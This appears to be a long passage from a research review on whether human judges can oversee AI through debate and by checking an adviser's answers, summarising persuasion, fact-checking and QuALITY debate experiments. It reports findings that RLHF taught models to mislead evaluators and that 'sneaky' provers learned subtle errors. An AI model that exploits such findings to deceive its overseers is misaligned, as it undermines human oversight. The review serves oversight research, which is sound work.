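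Participants also seemed unable to tell true claims from false ones, which is more worrying for oversight. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

### When the persuader argues for a wrong answer

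Most policy questions have no agreed answer, so a shift of opinion on them can't count as an improvement or a mistake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz instead. In its main experiment, 888 participants took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and the rest chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

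For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. This is nearly the same as consultancy. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

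| Condition | Accuracy | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was the stronger persuader in both directions. To see whether its arguments helped overall, we can average the two rows for each kind of persuader, since right and wrong assignments were equally likely:

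$$\frac{82.4 + 55.1}{2} \approx 68.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{78.0 + 62.4}{2} = 70.2$$

The conversations changed many answers but barely changed accuracy. Quiz takers who talked to Claude were right about 69% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who talked to a person and 70% for those who worked alone.

Quiz takers seem to have given up wrong answers about twice as readily as right ones, which suggests that they did not follow arguments blindly. Of every 100 answers they would have given alone, about 70 would have been right and 30 wrong. Claude's correct arguments fixed about 12 of the 30 wrong answers (41%), while its incorrect arguments turned about 15 of the 70 right ones wrong (22%). These are net figures, because the researchers compared separate groups and did not ask for an answer before each conversation. Accuracy did not improve because there were many more right answers to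 lose.

On harder questions, where people working alone would be right only half the time, the same two rates would raise accuracy from 50% to about 55%. But the rates might change with difficulty. People may have kept their right answers because they already knew them, not because they noticed that Claude's argument was bad. If so, they would be easier to mislead on harder questions, where a judge most needs help. The researchers recommend using questions that people get right about half the time.

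A second experiment replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. Average accuracy across the two DeepSeek conditions was 70.7%, nearly five points lower than for people working alone. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, but the human persuaders in that comparison came from the first experiment.

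### Complex wording and confident wording

The researchers suggest that Claude's long, complex messages signalled expertise, but their statistical test did not include the readability scores. It covered message length, emotional tone and three kinds of word:

- hedges, such as "maybe";
- boosters, such as "deeply";
- maximisers, such as "completely".

The test, called mediation analysis, first estimates how much more of a feature Claude's messages contained, and then how strongly that feature predicted whether quiz takers followed the persuader. Multiplying the two gives the part of Claude's lead that the feature might explain. In a model with all five features, only maximisers had a statistically clear effect, of about 1.4 percentage points out of a lead of roughly eight. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

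There is some evidence that sounding certain made Claude more persuasive, but the idea that complex wording persuades people remains a guess. The evidence on certainty does not extend to newer models. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximisers and boosters than people did but was still more persuasive, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. Message length could explain both sets of results, since a longer message has room for more claims.

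Claude's influence also weakened during the quiz. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and fell by about one point with each further question. The lead shrank because quiz takers became harder to mislead, while they continued to accept arguments for correct answers. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Quiz takers seem to have learned to resist Claude's misleading arguments, although those who resisted once may simply know more.

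### When someone argues back

In an Oxford-style debate, one side argues for a motion and the other against it, and the audience decides who won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 such debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people who did not know the debaters' identities rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters.

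Raters scored Llama higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Its better presentation did not lead to many extra wins. Having an opponent may cancel out AI persuasion, but Llama was also older and weaker than the models that beat elite debaters in one-to-one conversations, and a win rate doesn't measure how far opinions shift.

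The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the person or the AI. A good argument may have caused both the verdict and the shift, or people may give the win to whichever side they end up agreeing with. The motions had no known answer, so the experiment could not show whether the better-supported side won.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied both debaters and audiences. People debated ChatGPT or a version of GPT-4 with explicit rules of argument, on topics they chose themselves and usually felt strongly about. Only 11% of those who faced the rule-following version said they had changed their minds, and fewer did so with ChatGPT.

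Listeners changed their minds much more often than participants did. The researchers turned the transcripts into audio, with similar voices for both sides, and played it to 15 people. On average, about seven of them reported changing their minds after a debate. A debate judge, like a listener, has no case to defend, so the figure for listeners is probably more useful than the low figure for participants.

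In the same study, five professional annotators scored the arguments, for example on whether the reasons were relevant, and then named a winner. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on the winner. People can apparently agree on the quality of each argument and still disagree about who won, perhaps because they give the arguments different weight.

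### Does it help to know that an AI is arguing?

de Wynter and Yuan divided their 15 listeners into three groups of five. One group did not know that AI was involved, one knew that at least one debater was an AI, and one knew exactly which. The first group reported changing their minds 62% of the time. The other two did so 34% and 35% of the time.

Persuasion was almost 50% lower among the listeners who were warned, but with five people in a group, one or two who change their minds easily could produce much of that difference. The listeners also reported their own changes of mind, and those who knew about the AI may have been reluctant to admit that it had swayed them.

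Other evidence suggests that labels matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Their own experiments did not use labels, but participants rated how human their partner seemed. The AI was more persuasive when it wrote its usual long, fast replies than when the researchers slowed it down, even though it seemed less human.

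Differences in study design could explain the disagreement. A label on a short message is easy to ignore, while listeners who know that one of two speakers is an AI may spend the debate trying to work out which. In the quiz, people knew from the start that their partner might be an AI, and still followed Claude more than they followed human persuaders. They became warier after seeing it argue confidently for answers they knew to be wrong, so experience of an AI's mistakes may protect people better than a label does.

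None of these studies shows that an AI label makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. People who are persuaded less often reject some good arguments along with the bad ones. In oversight debates, both debaters are AI systems and the judge knows it, so any general suspicion of AI applies to the honest debater as well as the dishonest one.

### From persuasive AI to unsafe debate

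In the 2026 experiments, AI models out-persuaded world-class debaters, and people couldn't tell when the models' claims were false. The obvious inference is that a human judge has little chance against them. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems with harmful goals could sway the people who audit them.

More persuasive AI does not necessarily favour the liar in a debate, because the judge hears two systems with similar abilities. The effect depends on whether the truthful side gains more from the added persuasiveness. The policy experiments don't show which side gains more, because the issues had no correct answers. The quiz had correct answers, but no opponent told the quiz takers what was wrong with Claude's case. A reader who would miss a false claim on their own might recognise it once someone explained the error.

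Persuasion seems to depend partly on the number of claims, and making a claim can take fewer words than refuting it, so an AI might make more claims than an opponent has room to refute. Word limits don't remove this problem. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made fewer factual claims in total when the researchers restricted it to short messages, but it made roughly one per 30 words, compared with one per 50 when it could write freely. At the higher rate, an opponent with the same word limit who needed 60 words to refute each claim could answer only half of them.

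Under the original rules of debate, a debater loses if the opponent exposes a single flaw in their argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. A judge who does this could see an opponent refute six of 12 claims and still be impressed by the other six.

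## Checking the arguments of a single AI adviser

In the quiz experiments, software assigned the AI an answer to argue for, and half of those answers were wrong. People who ask an AI model a question normally get the model's own best answer, which is usually right. This makes the adviser more useful, but it also means that people who check its arguments must judge them more accurately to do better than they would by simply agreeing.

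### The deference baseline

Checking improves on an adviser's answers only if the reader beats the deference baseline, the score for accepting every answer unread.

Suppose the adviser is right with probability $p$, and the reader accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. On a question with two possible answers, the reader's accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b),$$

which is higher than the baseline of $p$ only when

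$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the reader rejects wrong answers divided by the rate at which they reject right ones. This ratio has to be above three if the adviser is right 75% of the time, above nine at 90%, and above 99 at 99%. Rejecting a right answer lowers accuracy as much as rejecting a wrong one raises it, and a good adviser gives many more right answers than wrong ones. As an AI gets better, a reader whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from improving its answers to making them worse.

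The baseline matters less if the aim is to train the AI. A judge who always agrees gives every answer the same reward, so the AI learns nothing. A judge who scores below the baseline but accepts right answers more often than wrong ones still provides some useful feedback.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could beat the baseline. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose these subjects because few participants would already know the answers.

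Participants first answered alone and said how confident they were. They then questioned GPT-3.5 however they liked and answered again, spending about seven minutes on a typical question. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants knew that the model was usually right but not always. They also had tips on how to question it, such as asking for relevant facts before an answer.

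People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% when they used the model, but the model alone did better, at 75% (p = 0.007). The researchers had predicted that people with the model would beat the model alone.

The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the model's answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the alternative. The probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81 on this measure, so the change was

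$$\ln\frac{0.81}{0.19} - \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} = 1.45 - 0.12 = 1.33.$$

In other words, the odds they gave the model's answer almost quadrupled. Log-odds are useful because equal changes in percentage points can reflect very different changes of mind. Going from 50% to 59% is a small change and adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 99% reduces doubt from one in ten to one in a hundred and adds 2.40.

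On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 even when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only to some extent. Of the 192 questions on which the model's original answer was wrong, participants got 72 right (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 18% wrong when the model was right. They therefore rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but needed to do so more than three times as often.

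Participants were worse at checking than even the 72 successes suggest. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. The other 12 included slips, cases of prior knowledge and conversations that produced nothing useful. The 40 real catches are only about a fifth of the model's original errors, and many depended on contradictions that a more consistent model might not make.

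### Reading arguments for both answers

Half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each answer before they began their conversation, which made the task similar to a one-round debate. They finished with an accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Only the group that didn't read the arguments was clearly less accurate than the model, which scored 75%. This doesn't show that the arguments helped, because the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly (p = 0.43).

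The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. Participants who had read both sides answered those questions more accurately (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Across all questions, they also moved less towards the model's answer, by 1.07 instead of 1.60. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit on wrong answers with AI judges.

But participants who read both sides had Brier scores about 14% worse than the others (0.376 compared with 0.329). They had become more doubtful of a model that was right three times out of four, so their doubts were often misplaced. The same doubts would have improved their scores if the model had been wrong more often. Whether reading both sides helps therefore depends partly on the adviser's error rate, which people overseeing a new AI system may not know.

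### Online research made people surer of wrong answers

A few minutes of conversation without outside sources is a weak test of whether people can check an argument. For their second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. The questions covered subjects similar to those in the first experiment. For each one, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

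Half of the participants also received lists of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers. The lists didn't help. Participants with them scored 73% and those without them scored 74%. This may be partly because the lists were poor. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

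Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), one participant explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

This reasoning has some merit, because an answer is more likely to be right if a careful search could have exposed an error and didn't. But some searches should expose the error, so a person who weighs evidence well should on average become less confident in wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, and suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have erred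 on questions where easily found web pages support the wrong answer. With only 12 wrong answers, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who had seen the answers, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with 12 among those who hadn't. Seeing the AI's answer first may have held back the best researchers as well as helping the worst, though ten people are too few to be sure.

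This could also affect debate. A judge often knows or can guess which answer the AI prefers. For example, if an AI system says it is safe and the debate is about whether that is true, the judge knows the system's answer before the debate starts. Recchia and colleagues warn that knowing this could bias a judge under any oversight method, and they recommend testing for that bias.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

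Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an AI assistant. Some were exam questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. People with the assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

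The experiment had only five participants for each task. The researchers excluded one person from each, because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% compared with 57% on the exam questions) and better than the model. They wanted participants who lacked knowledge that the AI could supply.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 compared with 5.8). The researchers suggest that participants may have followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's answer.

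This rule can beat both the person and the AI without any skill at judging arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right on 70% of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets the first 30% right and 70% of the rest, for a total of

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.79.$$

This beats the AI by nine points, all from questions the person can answer and the AI gets wrong. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points, and it disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the person can answer.

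The evidence that people followed this rule is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the link between the two doesn't show that questioning the AI was useless. That link didn't appear on the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. Their success there must have another explanation, perhaps that they could check the assistant's answers against parts of the story.

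### When the explanation is wrong

Fact-checking experiments show how badly a poor explanation can mislead readers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with a short explanation. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

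| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The 69% is calculated from the two figures beside it. ChatGPT's explanations were as useful overall as the Wikipedia passages and took readers one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Those who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

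Reading both sides protected people from ChatGPT's errors but made them less accurate when it was right. Because it was usually right, the loss was larger than the gain. Even the 56% may overstate how well people would do with debaters trained to win, who would argue for their assigned sides. ChatGPT sometimes failed to do so, and then both arguments reached the same conclusion and revealed the answer.

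A longer argument may not protect readers either. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4o agents debate whether a news claim is true and other agents decide who won. Readers saw the debate together with the verdict, so they were checking the conclusion of a single system. Some participants saw the system's output, some saw a professional fact-check from the website Snopes, and some saw both. All of them knew that explanations might be unreliable, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers.

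The system's readers judged 81% of claims correctly when the system was right and 47% when it was wrong. People who saw only the claims scored about 66% and 64% respectively. On the claims that the system got wrong, people who read only the Snopes article scored 82%, while those who also read the AI debate scored 72%, so the mistaken AI argument cancelled much of the benefit of the accurate, human-written article.

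Three of these experiments give enough information to compare readers with the deference baseline. The final figure for Han and colleagues is calculated by assuming the system is right 78% of the time, as it was on the full set of Snopes claims.

| | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Si and colleagues, verdict and explanation | Han and colleagues, AI debate with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
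| Adviser's accuracy | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Readers wrong when adviser was right | 18% | 13% | 19% |
| Readers right when adviser was wrong | 38% | 35% | 47% |
| Ratio of these two rates | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Ratio needed to beat the adviser | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Readers' accuracy | 71% | 74% | about 73% |

In all three experiments, readers rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, but they would have scored four or five points higher by agreeing with the adviser every time. Current models are much stronger than these advisers and are right more often, so readers would have to judge their answers more accurately to do better than always agreeing.

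### Does the explanation help at all?

Readers might follow wrong advice because of the AI's prediction, whatever its explanation says. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, separated the effects of the prediction and the explanation. Their 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person had passed a school course or earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

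The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy (p = 0.44). People who read a neutral explanation followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its prediction, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further and mainly slowed people down. About 30% of participants beat GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, and about 23% did when they read a persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

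Explanations could add little in this task because participants already had the facts, which did not settle whether a student had passed. An argument about a proof or a document may contain a step that a careful reader can check, which would make the argument more useful.

When an AI model deliberately misleads people, correcting it afterwards may help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. But a later correction reversed the effect of promoting the theory,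 which is encouraging for debate because the opponent can supply the correction. In the Snopes experiment, accurate articles helped people less when shown beside a mistaken AI argument, but those articles were not replies to the argument.

### Training for approval

These experiments mostly tested how well people check existing models. Training a model on people's judgements could make its outputs harder to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people check a model's outputs from before and after such training, without telling them which were which.

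Thirty-five experienced readers could consult a long passage and had three minutes to check each answer about it. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The researchers tried two training rewards for the passage questions, one modelled on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. The reward for programs was modelled on the students' habit of running a few simple tests.

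| Task and training reward | Errors by evaluators, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' answers, but it made the wrong ones much more convincing. In one case, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. The students tried at least as hard with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, but the faulty programs often passed every test and were harder to follow.

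The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is very little time to check an answer about a long passage. The evaluators also had no opponent to point out flaws, as they would in a debate. Still, the models became more misleading without being told to deceive anyone, because the training rewarded whatever looked right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

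### Training for legibility

Rewarding correctness alone has a different drawback. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that were hard for people to check in limited time. The researchers wanted legible solutions, clear enough that a reader would spot any error.

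They therefore trained a large model in two roles. It earned rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. An ideal checker would accept every correct solution from the helpful role and reject every wrong one from the sneaky role, so that $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in the formula for the deference baseline.

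As this training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the model was trained to convince a small AI model, not people. However, the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, whose errors grew subtler. A developer who uses only the helpful role gets clearer solutions, but this assumes that the model is trying to help. In a debate, the judge would face both kinds of argument, and the honest debater would have to gain more from clarity than the dishonest one gained from subtlety. The training also relied on problems with known answers, which the researchers used to decide which solutions to reward.

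## Judging debates about a text the judge cannot fully read

An opponent might help readers catch some of the errors they miss when they check a single adviser. Four experiments published between 2022 and 2024 tested this with questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw little or none of it. The first two found no benefit from debate, but the two later ones found that it helped.

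### The QuALITY questions

All four experiments drew on *QuALITY*, a reading test that researchers at New York University built for AI models (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. The question writers read the whole text before writing their questions.

The team then tried each question on two groups of readers. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and another five seconds to pick one of four answers. Other people read the whole text without a time limit. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the rushed readers got them wrong. Three new readers with unlimited time then answered a sample of the questions, and their majority vote was right on 89% of the hard ones.

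The hard questions therefore suit a debate experiment well, because people can usually answer them after reading the story but often can't after a glance. Careful readers said only about a quarter of the time that a hard question required a third or more of the text, so debaters who can quote the story might be able to settle many of these questions with a few well-chosen passages.

### Ninety seconds with the story

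In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotations, and the writers did not reply to each other. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

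The judges were 194 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They had 90 seconds per question and could search the full story in that time. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, for a total of about 13,000 judgments on the 1,472 questions the team released.

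The wrong answer in each pair was one that rushed readers had often picked, one that careful readers had called the most tempting, or both. The team reported accuracy separately for these three groups of questions.

| What the judge could see | Tempting to both | Tempting to rushed readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
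| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by four to ten points. Adding the arguments lowered it by two to five points, which the team treated as no clear effect.

The judges may have barely read the arguments. Two arguments of 500 characters are about 170 words in total and would take over half a minute to read at an ordinary speed. Yet the median judge took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, so judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. They were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, or had stopped using them after finding them misleading. These judges were no more or less accurate than those who used the arguments. A longer time limit might not have helped, since accuracy hardly differed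 between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot.

Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, called the result only a very slight reason to think debate would be hard to use. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the debate method, replied that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions, and that it would be a significant surprise if they couldn't. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about a short story, was less hopeful. People often can't tell which words gave them their impression of what a text implies, so an honest debater may be unable to point to the evidence.

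### Adding a rebuttal

The same group then tested whether judges needed to see the arguments rebutted. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers rebutted the existing arguments. One question was whether an alien ship that had captured some people was trying to deliver them unharmed to its master or to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for bounty hunters pointed out that the ship referred to several "masters" who wanted the captives undamaged. The rebuttal writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's statement that its masters only wished to question and examine the passengers.

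This time the team tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 most accurate. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the full story throughout. They gave one verdict after reading the arguments and another after reading the rebuttals, and they could abstain. For comparison, they also judged questions with the story and quotations but no arguments.

After reading the rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were fairly sure, the proportion of wrong verdicts was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%).

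Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the failure. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and gave them average scores above seven out of ten. They also found that between 85% and 90% of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But they noticed that some questions were about interpretation, such as a story's mood, and that both answers to these were defensible. This fits Barnes's worry about debating what a text implies.

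### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues changed the design so that the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn and quote up to 250 characters of the story. There was no time limit. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

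The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| Condition | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, and they needed fewer rounds than in consultancy. After points were deducted for extra rounds, human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than someone who said "50%" at the start and stopped.

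The ten-point lead over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It may also partly reflect a different mix of participants, because the team began running consultancies months after debates. The lead remained barely significant after the researchers adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.049).

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it often repeated quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

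### AI debaters and practised judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from debate between AI debaters. The judges again saw only quotations from the story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn and 900 words per debate. Consultants could use up to 300 words per turn.

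The team made the debaters more persuasive with a method called best-of-16. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the version that made the debater's answer look most likely to be right.

Software checked every quotation against the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it. The check shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. The debater may still misrepresent what they mean or leave out a next sentence that contradicts them.

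The team recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training phase. It chose them by how well they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, not by how often they were right, because developers won't know the right answers when they use debate in practice. After five weeks of trial batches, the judges had four weeks to work through the final test of 47 questions, and they made 953 judgments.

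| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 60% is only a rough baseline because it comes from a separate batch of questions. Still, people who judged a debate without reading the story did about as well as Pang and colleagues' careful readers had done on hard questions. Those readers would probably have scored above 89% on the questions Khan and colleagues used, because every untimed reader had answered them correctly.

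In debates, human judges were slightly underconfident in their verdicts. They gave about two thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. A developer could use these confident verdicts and send the other questions for more scrutiny.

### Why did hiding the story help?

The experiments differ in several ways, including what the researchers compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations and a quick look at the story. If they had compared arguments and quotations with the story alone, they would have reported a gain of one to five points in the single-turn study. The later teams tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one adviser who is wrong half the time, which is an easier baseline to beat than genuine quotations.

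Michael and colleagues suggest that the larger gap in knowledge also mattered. Judges who can search the story have another source of information and may pay little attention to the debaters. The earlier studies also left less room for improvement, because judges with only the story and quotations were already right about 74% of the time. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the four experiments gave people the same debates with and without access to the story.

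They also conjecture that longer debates help because a debater who may face another reply has more reason not to lie. But adding a rebuttal did not improve the judges' accuracy in the two-turn study. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, using AI judges, and found that extra rounds didn't improve accuracy and made weaker judges worse. Because the number of rounds was fixed in these debates, the results can't show whether the possibility of another reply keeps debaters honest. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

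The researchers in the 2023 study also thought it helped that judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript. The questions therefore probably weren't what made the 2023 study succeed. However, its debaters were human, and they may have answered questions better than GPT-4-Turbo, which Khan and colleagues used.

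Verified quotations can't explain the difference between the earlier and later results, since Parrish and colleagues' writers also took their quotations directly from the text. Judges do seem to rely heavily on quotations in all of these debates. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate without the quotations, but were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Human judges in the single-turn study showed the same pattern. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey on this, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The debaters' arguments may therefore help the wrong side more than the right one, at least when a passage from the story can settle the question.

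The effects of practice and selection are harder to assess. Judges in the single-turn study improved by about four points with experience, but they improved equally in every condition, so practice didn't make the arguments more useful. The two-turn study kept only its better judges and still found no benefit. Khan and colleagues' judges were 86% to 92% accurate in every batch of GPT-4 debates that they read without asking questions, including the first. This suggests that five weeks of practice was not essential, although results might differ with less careful judges.

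The gap in knowledge is the best remaining explanation, but mostly because the evidence for the others is weak.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

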